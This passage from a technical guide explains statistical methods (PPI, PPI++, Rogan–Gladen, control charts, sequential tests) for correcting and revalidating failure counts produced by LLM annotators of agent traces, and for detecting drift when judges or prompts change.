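A λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a λ of 0 leaves out the LLM labels. The best value is the covariance between the human and LLM labels, divided by the variance of the LLM labels and multiplied by the unread share of traces. In this sample it is 0.76, so the estimate is 16% + 0.76 × (15% − 14%), or 16.8%.

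For yes-or-no labels, a more intuitive calculation also gives 16.8%. Of the 14 flags that people checked, 12 were real failures (86%), and four of the 86 non-flags they checked were missed failures (4.7%). The calculation counts each flag as 0.86 of a failure and each non-flag as 0.047, then averages over all 1,642 traces.

Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, treat this kind of correction as a missing-data problem, because unread traces have no human labels. If the team chose the checked traces at random, it knows why the other labels are missing, and the estimate is valid even if the LLM annotator is poor. A better LLM annotator narrows the confidence interval. Switching to a newer model should leave the estimate about the same, provided the new model relabels both the checked and the unread traces.

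### Which correction is more precise?

The table compares 95% margins of error for 100 randomly checked traces and 1,542 unread ones, using the example's recall and specificity. The margins for the rare mode are rough because 100 traces would contain only one or two such failures.

| Method | Mode in 15.6% of traces | Mode in 1.5% of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±7.1 points | ±2.4 points |
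| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.4 points | ±4.8 points |
| PPI | ±5.1 points | ±3.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.8 points | ±2.1 points |

For the common failure mode, every correction improves on the human labels alone, and PPI++ is as precise as having people read 222 traces without an LLM annotator. For the rare mode, Rogan–Gladen doubles the margin of error, so a team would do better to ignore the LLM's labels than to correct them this way. PPI++ avoids this problem by giving little weight to an unhelpful annotator.

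Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ranking of the three corrections holds in large samples whenever the annotator is imperfect. They also show that no standard method using the same yes-or-no labels can beat PPI++ with the best λ.

Chen and colleagues then tried the methods on human preferences between chatbot answers, with 41 to 49 human labels for each comparison. The average width of the 90% intervals was 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals covered most of the range from 0 to 1, so they were of no practical use. By the ordinary formula, the human labels alone would have given narrower intervals than any of the three methods, about 0.24 to 0.26, so the weak judges (J of 0.14 to 0.46) apparently added nothing.

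Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the Rogan–Gladen correction. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot preferences was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark. If recall and specificity are equal and below 85%, the correction can't reduce the variance, whatever the failure rate.

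When human labels are very scarce, a team can also accept a little bias to get a steadier estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate, recall and false-flag rate together, but only allows error rates within a plausible range calculated from the human labels. It also keeps the failure rate between 0 and 1. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when the judge was modelled separately at different levels of its confidence.

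### When the checked traces differ from the rest

PPI assumes that the average gap between human labels and the annotator's labels is the same in the checked and unread traces. Random selection ensures this, apart from chance differences. If the team deliberately drew some traces more often, sampling weights correct for it. The gap in an old validation sample may not match the gap in the unread traces.

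Suppose the checked traces come from an earlier month when the failure occurred in 30% of them, and it now occurs in 15.6%, while the annotator's recall and specificity have stayed the same. People found the failure 4.9 points more often than the annotator did in the old sample. Adding 4.9 points to the current flagged share of 14.4% gives 19.3%, well above the true rate. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 15.6% because it requires only that recall and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations.

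The advantage disappears if the error rates change too, which they may well do. A new agent can make subtler mistakes or write longer traces, and either could lower recall. For a fixed set of traces, using PPI++ with a fresh random sample is safer. If only old human labels are available, Rogan–Gladen's assumption is more plausible, but the team still has to justify it.

### How many human reviews can the annotator save?

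In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Jane Paik Kim turns these ideas into a way to plan a study. In the first stage, the LLM labels all N traces. In the second, people review n of them, chosen with probabilities that the team sets in advance. Kim combines the two with a doubly robust estimator:

estimate = average over all traces of [prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection]

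The prediction is the human label the team expects given the LLM's label, such as 0.86 for a flag. The second part applies only to reviewed traces. "Doubly robust" means the estimate is valid if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. The team set the selection chances itself, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

If every trace has the same chance π of review, the variance is

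variance = (σ² / N) × [1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 − R²)]

where σ² is the variance of the human labels and R² is the squared correlation between those labels and the predictions. The 1 in the square brackets is what would remain if people read every trace. The rest is the penalty for the traces they didn't read, and it shrinks as the LLM predicts human labels better.

Kim sets this equal to σ² / n*, the variance of an ordinary study in which people review n* traces and nobody uses an LLM. Solving for the number of reviews gives

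n = n* × (1 − R²) × N / (N − n* × R²)

According to the formula, 65 human reviews plus 2,000 LLM labels give an estimate as precise as 200 human reviews alone when R² is 0.7.

The number of reviews needed can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 in this example, however many labels the LLM adds. Extra LLM labels therefore soon stop helping. When n* is 100 and R² is 0.8, doubling the LLM labels from 200 to 400 reduces the reviews needed from 33 to 25. When R² is 0.1, the same doubling reduces them only from 95 to 92.

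In the 1,000-decision example, R² is about 0.59, so the number of human reviews can fall by at most about 59%. The table shows how many human reviews would give the same precision as 100 human reviews alone if the LLM labelled 1,642 traces. The R² values for *AlphaDiana* and Im come from the counts in earlier sections.

| LLM labels compared with | R² | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| People, 1,000-decision example | 0.59 | 43 |
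| People, same error rates but a mode in 1.5% of traces | 0.21 | 80 |
| Person 2 in *AlphaDiana* | 0.48 | 54 |
| Person 1 in *AlphaDiana* | 0.15 | 86 |
| The benchmark's score, Im's small judge | 0.02 | 98 |

If each trace takes half an hour, the saving in the first row would be more than 28 hours. The two *AlphaDiana* rows use the same annotator on the same traces, so the saving also depends heavily on whose labels the team wants to predict. The method assumes the human labels are correct and doesn't fix errors in them.

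Kim warns that a small pilot can overestimate R², leading a team to plan too few reviews, and suggests using a cautiously low value. When the LLM and people flag failures at similar rates, R² is roughly kappa squared. In the ten-trace MAST comparison, for example, kappa's interval of 0.62 to 0.92, which already treats all 140 labels as independent, corresponds to an R² between about 0.38 and 0.85. Matching 100 reviews could therefore take from 17 to 64 reviews, and a cautious team would plan for 64.

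People can also review more traces from groups where the LLM predicts human labels poorly. Kim's example has two groups of 500 items, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The target is the precision that 200 human reviews would give without the LLM's labels. The smallest design that meets it needs 94 reviews, 33 from the well-predicted group and 61 from the other. Reviewing 150 and 45 instead would also meet the target, but that takes 195 reviews, more than twice as many.

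However, a plain random sample, with one review rate for both groups, would take about 102 reviews, so the best allocation saves only about 8% of them. When the two R² values are 0.6 and 0.3, Kim finds that it saves little more than 2%. A team that doesn't yet know its R² in each group loses little by using one rate.

### Can one validation sample serve several agents?

A developer comparing five agents can measure the annotator's error rates once and reuse them with Rogan–Gladen if recall and specificity are the same for every agent. With PPI++, the developer needs human labels from each agent.

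Reusing one agent's error rates to correct another agent's failure count can turn a small difference in the annotator's errors into a larger false difference between the agents. Suppose agents A and B both have a true failure rate of 15.6%, but the annotator's false-flag rate is 2.8% on A and 5.7% on B. The annotator would flag 14.4% of A's traces and 16.8% of B's, a false gap of 2.4 points. Correcting both with A's error rates would widen the gap to 3.2 points, because the formula divides the gap by J.

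Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how serious this can become with a weak judge. He compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
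| Rogan–Gladen, one shared sample | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a sample for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a sample for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the shared sample made a wrong answer much worse, and the resulting interval still excluded zero. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. But a small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were almost equal.

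*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested the idea on coding agents. Three LLM judges assessed patches from 35 agents for 250 software issues, and the projects' own tests provided the reference labels. Li compared 20 pairs of older and newer agent versions. The raw judge labels misstated the difference between versions by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the newer version's results with the judges' error rates on the older version raised the average error to 19.5 points.

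On the same issues, all three judges tended to accept more faulty patches from agents that solved more issues overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. The judges were also so weak that the correction would magnify the mismatch. The median error rates for Gemini 3.5 Flash imply a J of about 0.25, so the formula would multiply any mismatch by about four.

These judges saw only the issue and the patch, and they gave an overall verdict. An annotator that reads full traces with definitions of each failure mode may have more stable error rates. The formula would also magnify a mismatch much less with a J of 0.74, as in the 1,000-decision example. Still, Li found that applying one agent's error rates to another also increased the average error on *AgentRewardBench*, from 4.3 to 6.7 points, even though most of those evaluators read traces of web agents.

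It is safer to have people check traces from both agents on the same tasks, then apply PPI++ to the difference. The LLM saves less work here than for a single failure rate, because two versions of an agent usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, leaving less difference for the LLM to predict. With 80 checked tasks, Li's intervals were only 5% narrower than with human labels alone for the coding agents, and 13% narrower for the web agents. People could therefore check about 10% and 24% fewer tasks, respectively, for the same precision.

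In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose calibrating the judge on one system, then using a small set of reference labels from every other system to test whether the average prediction error is zero. If the test fails for a system, evaluators recalibrate or make no claim about its absolute score. In the paper's benchmark, the calibration carried over to three similar chatbots but failed for one designed to be unhelpful. The reference labels came from GPT-5 instead of people, so the study tests the procedure more than it tests agreement with human judgment.

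A small test can only catch large problems. At the example's error rates, 30 checked traces from a new agent would measure the average prediction error to within about 8 percentage points, so the agent could pass even if the old correction misstated its failure rate by 5 points. Those 30 labels are better used in the new agent's own PPI++ estimate than discarded after the test.

### What correction leaves unrepaired

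All these methods correct the totals but not the individual labels. For the mode flagged in 15% of the 1,642 traces, the corrected count is 269. But the annotator's list still contains 246 traces, about 39 of them false flags, and omits about 62 traces that have the failure. The correction doesn't identify any of these errors, so a developer who debugs ten traces from the list will still get one or two false flags on average.

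A corrected total also can't be divided among frameworks or failure modes without further checks. If all 39 false flags came from one framework, the overall estimate could be right while the comparison between frameworks was badly wrong. Each figure a team publishes needs its own correction, based on enough checked traces from that group, unless the team assumes that the annotator's error rates are the same in every group.

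## When should the check be repeated, and what should a failed check change?

A human check measures the error rates of one LLM annotator, with one prompt and one taxonomy, on one set of traces. If any of these changes, the error rates may no longer hold, and failure counts corrected with them may be wrong.

### What makes an old check expire

The best-documented reason to repeat the check is a new version of the annotating model, although the measurements come from LLMs that grade papers and essays rather than agent traces. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share that Claude Opus 5.5 rated as acceptable was 52 percentage points lower than the share for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out seven months earlier. Between two Gemini versions, the share fell by 53 points on 60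 papers. The two Opus versions still differed by 79 points on a smaller set after both were told that the conference accepts about 30% of papers.

The two Opus versions ranked papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers, so a comparison of rankings would have missed most of the change. The newer version also listed more weaknesses, with a median of 27 per paper against 12. When another model checked these weaknesses against the text of 30 papers, it found support for 83% of the newer version's points and 87% of the older one's. An upgraded failure annotator could likewise flag more failures because it notices more real ones. Human labels are needed to distinguish this from an increase in false flags.

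Switching to a newer model can make scores harsher or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Portuguese school essays. All five changes shifted the average score, by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. Three of the newer models were harsher and two were more lenient. One model became unavailable partway through the study, so a team can't count on going back to the old version. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) warns that providers may change a hosted model without notice.

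Editing the prompt can have a similar effect. When Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, told an unchanged Gemini model to score more strictly, its average scores for summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Guo's study, removing one sentence that asked reviewers not to inflate or deflate their scores raised the share of acceptable papers by 8 to 21 points.

The agents can also change while the annotator stays the same. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* cites an earlier analysis of three judges on *AgentRewardBench*. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs in the shortest third of the traces, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the only reason for the drop, but a team that validated its annotator on short traces should be wary when a new agent starts producing long ones.

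LLM annotators fine-tuned for the job have a related weakness. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on older, weaker models' answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The judges generally did worse on answers from newer, stronger models, and training on newer answers helped.

Finally, agents can start to fail in ways that the taxonomy doesn't cover. Zavattari and colleagues had no category for a badly worded clarifying question, so they proposed one as the first addition to the next version of their rules. Reviewers will notice such gaps sooner if they can record that none of the failure modes fits.

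### Checks after a change and checks on a calendar

A team can prepare for most of these changes by keeping a fixed set of traces with human labels, called anchors, and never using them to write prompts. Whenever the annotator changes, it labels the anchors again, which requires no new human reading. When reported failures rise, this also lets the team distinguish a change in the annotator from a change in the agents, because new agent behavior can't affect the labels on old traces, but a changed annotator can label them differently.

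For the same reason, anchors can't reveal that an unchanged annotator does badly on a new agent. That requires people to read new traces.

| What changed | Label the anchors again? | Collect new human labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator version or prompt | Yes, with both the old and the new version | Yes, if the anchors no longer resemble current traces |
| A definition in the taxonomy | Yes, once people have relabelled them under the new definition | Yes, for the changed failure mode |
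| Agent, framework or kind of task | No, because this would show no change | Yes, from the new traces |
| Reviewers keep finding a failure that has no name | Not yet | Yes, once the failure has a definition |
| Nothing that the team knows of | Yes, often | Yes, from a small random sample at fixed intervals |

The checks in the first four rows are triggered by an event and should happen before anyone relies on the new labels. The last row is a calendar check to catch silent model updates and slow changes in what users ask the agents to do. A team that makes only calendar checks could publish several weeks of bad counts after an upgrade it knew about, and one that checks only after known changes would miss a silent update.

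The number of anchors needed depends on the smallest change that matters. For the essay scores, Sunkavalli found that rescoring the same 20 essays would usually reveal four of the five version changes, but the smallest change required about 100 essays. Yes-or-no labels carry less information than scores. Suppose an upgrade raises an annotator's error rate from 6% to 12% by making 8% of the labels newly wrong and correcting 2%. An 80% chance of detecting that rise would require about 170 decisions labeled by both versions. With 14 labels per trace and a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same trace, the check would need about 28 traces.

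Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, propose using anchors to decide what kind of change has happened before switching judges. Their test uses 48 research proposals and about 200 calls to the models. It looks for three problems in this order:

1. The new judge no longer distinguishes good proposals from bad ones. The team should not use it.
2. The new judge ranks the proposals differently, by more than the judges' rankings vary when the same version scores them twice. The team should rescore everything or keep the old judge.
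3. The order is stable but the scores have moved up or down. The team can recalibrate them.

When Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, it gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so someone who read only the comments would have seen nothing wrong. The same two models showed no such collapse on code reviews, which is a good reason to choose anchors from the material the annotator will label.

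With failure labels, the first problem would look like an annotator flagging nearly every trace or almost none. The second would look like an annotator flagging about as many traces as before, but different ones, which a team would miss if it compared only the totals. For the third problem, fresh human labels can correct the counts.

Anchors can also understate a change in strictness. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's anchors but by 0.73 on the larger pool of proposals.

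### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the annotator's error rate was 6% at the last check, and the team wants to know if it has doubled. The sample size for comparing a new sample with a known rate is

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ is the rate the team wants to detect. The constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the rise. With rates of 6% and 12%, the answer is about 123 independent labels. That means 62 hours of reading for one label per trace, or about ten hours if people mark all 14 failure modes and the correlation is 0.1.

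The formula is approximate because errors come in whole numbers. If the team treats 12 or more errors among 123 labels as an alarm, it will detect a doubled error rate 82% of the time, but 6.6% of checks will give a false alarm when the rate hasn't changed. Requiring 13 errors reduces these figures to 73% and 3.4%.

The figure of 123 labels also depends on knowing the old error rate exactly. If the team estimated that rate from a sample the same size as the new one, each sample would need about 280 labels. A team that originally checked only ten traces will therefore struggle to show that the error rate has changed, however carefully it does the second check.

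Testing every month also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% risk, 12 independent tests have a 46% risk of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²). Testing after every new label raises the risk further. Li simulated a monitor that rescored one anchor for every five new items and reran an ordinary 5% test on recent results each time. It raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where the judge had not changed.

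### Control charts

A control chart is the simplest remedy for monthly checks. It plots each month's error rate against a limit set well above normal variation, usually three standard errors:

upper limit = p₀ + 3 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

With an error rate of 6% and 123 labels a month, the limit is 12.4%, so 16 errors trigger an alarm. If the error rate stays the same, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.3% in a month and 3.4% in a year. However, this limit makes detection slower. If the error rate doubles, the chance of an alarm is 41% in any one month and 79% within three months.

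A cumulative chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up evidence from several months. In this example, the team would start at zero, add each month's errors, subtract 10.7, and never let the total fall below zero. At the old error rate, a typical month has about 7.4 errors, so the total stays near zero. Three months with 12, 14 and 13 errors would bring it to 6.9, though none of them would trigger the simpler chart. The team would set the alarm level by simulating the chart with a stable error rate.

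Li tested the Page–Hinkley method, which is closely related to the cumulative chart, on assistant answers. It raised a false alarm in 8% of unchanged streams and detected a real change from one Gemini version to another in only 8% of streams. That change was hard to detect because it moved average scores by at most 0.07.

### Sequential tests

In a sequential test, reviewers read one trace at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. The team keeps a running score to distinguish a 6% error rate from a 12% one. Each wrong label adds the natural logarithm of 0.12/0.06, or 0.693, and each correct label subtracts 0.066. With the earlier 5% and 80% targets, a score of 2.77 or higher triggers an alarm, and a score of −1.56 or lower ends the check with a pass.

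Twenty-four correct labels in a row are enough to pass the test, and four wrong ones in a row are enough to fail it. On average, the test takes about 66 labels if the error rate is still 6% and 76 if it has doubled, compared with 123 for the fixed sample. It needs fewer labels because it can stop early, so the team has to set the pass and fail limits before starting. The reviewer also needs to check traces in random order, because starting with the short ones may end the test too soon.

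Wald's test ends once it reaches a decision. For monitoring with no fixed end, Li uses an e-process, which works like a series of bets. The team starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the judge has changed, at odds that would be fair if it hasn't. The team raises an alarm if the money reaches 20 units. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the team checks.

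With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new items, Li's e-process raised a false alarm in 3% of unchanged streams. It detected the Gemini version change in 97% of streams, after a median of about 500 items, or 100 rescored anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 new items, it detected the change in 7% of streams. These results are for scores of chatbot answers, and yes-or-no failure labels may need more anchors.

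*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* applies the same idea to estimates based on random human checks. Its simulations recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every run, up to 3,000 runs. In only 53.5% of cases did all the intervals contain the true rate, compared with 99.5% for wider intervals designed to be recalculated repeatedly. That guarantee holds only if the agent stays the same and tasks are drawn independently, so a team should start a new series after each agent update.

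### Acceptance sampling

Factories have long used acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a delivery without inspecting every item. For agent traces, the equivalent of a delivery is a batch of LLM labels, such as one month's output. The team checks a fixed number of randomly chosen labels and accepts the batch if the number of errors is within a preset limit. Otherwise, it holds the batch back until people have relabelled it or found the cause of the errors.

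If a team accepts any batch with up to 12 errors in a sample of 123 labels, a batch with a 6% error rate passes about 97% of the time. A batch with a 12% error rate still passes 27% of the time, and one with an 18% error rate passes about 1% of the time. A team that finds 27% too risky needs a larger sample or a stricter limit, though a stricter limit would also reject more good batches.

Acceptance sampling suits teams that release failure counts in batches, because it determines what happens to each batch. A control chart is better for detecting a gradual decline in the annotator's performance. Both can use the same monthly labels.

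### Finding the cause before making a repair

A failed check doesn't tell the team what to repair. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, set out a procedure for finding out whether the fault lies with the model, the written definitions or the human labels. They call it a codebook audit, a codebook being the document that defines the labels and the rules for applying them. It has five steps:

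1. Find the labels with unusually low F1, or with a large gap between precision and recall.
2. Find out which other labels the model confuses them with.
3. Read five to ten examples of each common confusion and decide on the cause.
4. Rewrite a definition only if the same repairable fault recurs in most of the examples.
5. Test the new definitions on documents that nobody used in the earlier steps.

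In the third step, the reviewer may also conclude that a case needs a new decision about what the label should mean, not just better wording.

Tai and Li tried this on two published codebooks with Llama 3.3 70B as the annotator. One codebook sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. They used 573 reports to find problems and another 1,045 to test the repairs. The weakest label was "other", with an F1 of 0.40. Its definition mostly explained what didn't belong elsewhere, so Tai and Li added conditions for what does belong there. They also narrowed "assassination", which had covered any body found with marks of violence, to victims who were deliberately singled out.

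They left another weak label unchanged. The model found only 46% of government attacks on civilians, but the human labels were inconsistent, with different labels on near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses.

The second codebook sorts politicians' statements about European summits into claiming credit, sharing it, shifting blame, or describing events. One rule classified statements with "must" or "should" as descriptive, but another allowed statements about the future to count as giving credit. Resolving this conflict raised F1 for sharing credit from 0.59 to 0.65 on 321 new statements, while F1 for descriptive statements fell from 0.62 to 0.61.

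The same method should work for a failure taxonomy, which also consists of written definitions with awkward boundaries. But traces are much longer than reports or statements, so reading five to ten examples of each confusion could take hours.

### Which repair fits which cause?

If the definition is unclear, the team should rewrite it and record both wordings and the reason for the change. If the definition is clear but the annotator applies it badly, worked examples may help, as they did for the MAST annotator. The examples should show both sides of the difficult boundary. For the median run, they could be one trace with no real test, one with a single easy test and one with a test that checks the wrong thing.

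Neither repair helps if the annotator's input was missing the tool result needed to decide the label. The team then needs to add that result and label the affected traces again.

When a failure depends on a fact that software can look up, a fixed rule is usually a better choice than another prompt, as it was for the forbidden database changes in Im's study. The team can keep the LLM annotator for the other failure modes. The team should still check the rule occasionally, because a new tool or log format can break it.

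Sometimes the LLM annotator's labels for one cluster of traces remain unreliable after every repair. People can then label that cluster while the LLM handles the rest. If the cluster makes up 10% of the 1,642 MAST traces, reading all of it would take about 82 hours. If the team needs only a failure rate, a random sample from the cluster is enough and takes less time.

A team should withdraw a result if the annotator's errors could change its conclusion and there are no suitable human labels to correct it. Suppose a team reports that framework A fails less often than framework B, then learns that a stricter version of the annotator labelled B's traces. The comparison isn't valid until one version has labelled both sets and people have checked a sample from each. The team can keep counts from before the version change.

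To find the affected results, the team needs to record the model, prompt and taxonomy versions and the date with every label. The control chart above takes about two and a half monthly checks on average to flag a doubled error rate, so the problem will often have started before the latest batch.

### Why a repaired annotator needs fresh traces

The traces that exposed a problem are a poor test of its repair, because the team has read them, written definitions around them and perhaps put some into the prompt as examples. Tai and Li's results on the violence reports show how much this can matter. The table gives the F1 gains on the reports they used to design the repairs and on new ones.

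| Label | Gain on the original 573 reports | Gain on 1,045 new reports |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Riot | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Assassination | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Average of all 12 labels | 0.03 | 0.00 |

On new reports, the fix to the "other" label worked, and "riot" improved although nobody had changed its definition. But the average improvement across all labels disappeared, and the share of government attacks on civilians that the model found fell from 33% to 26%. That drop may be due to chance, but revalidation should cover every failure mode, including those the team didn't mean to change.

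Trying several prompts on the same traces inflates the score even if nobody reads the traces. If five prompts are all 90% accurate and the team tests each on the same 50 traces, the best will score about 95% on average. Fang and colleagues advise keeping the final human-labelled set separate from prompt examples and training data. They also recommend deciding in advance how much agreement is enough, which gives the team a reason to stop editing the prompt and makes it harder to lower the standard later.

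For a repair aimed at one kind of error, Tai and Li give a rough sample size. A revision that corrects about eight items and spoils none is large enough to detect, so the sample should contain about

n = 8 / p

items with the relevant human label, where p is the share of them affected by the error. If the annotator misses 23% of traces with incomplete verification, the team needs about 35 traces that really have this failure. If 30% of all traces have it, that means reading about 116 random ones. A repair that fixes only half of the misses would need twice as many. The old and new annotators should label the same fresh traces, since this shows which labels the repair fixed and which it spoiled.

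A repair may also work for only one model. When Tai and Li repeated their study with Gemma 4 31B, the new definitions for political violence helped Gemma too. But a definition of sharing credit that they wrote for Gemma raised its F1 for that label by 0.04 and lowered Llama's by 0.03. A team that repairs its definitions and upgrades the annotator at the same time should therefore validate the combination it will use.

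### Why old traces need new labels

Labels from before and after a successful repair to the annotator are not comparable. Suppose a failure mode occurs in 15.6% of traces every month, and a better prompt raises the annotator's recall from 0.77 to 0.90 without changing its false-flag rate. The share of traces flagged will rise from 14.4% to 16.4%. On a chart of failures over time, the agents will seem to have got worse, although their failure rate hasn't changed.

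Sunkavalli calculated that if a school switched its essay grader from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good groups of students, the second group's average would appear to drop by 133 points out of 1,000. Calibrating each version separately on 100 human-scored essays removed almost all of this false decline on average, although a single calibration would typically still be off by about seven points.

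For agent traces, the cleanest solution is to run the repaired annotator on all the old traces in the comparison. This takes computing time but no human reading, provided the definitions haven't changed. If a definition has changed, people must also relabel that failure mode in the validation sample, because their earlier labels follow the old definition. They can keep their labels for the other 13 modes, except any whose boundary with the redefined mode has moved.

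If relabelling everything costs too much, the team can run the new version on a random sample of old traces and compare its labels with the old ones to measure how much the labelling has changed. The chart should then show the two versions as separate series, with the overlap marked. The team should keep the old labels, since the provider may withdraw the model that produced them.
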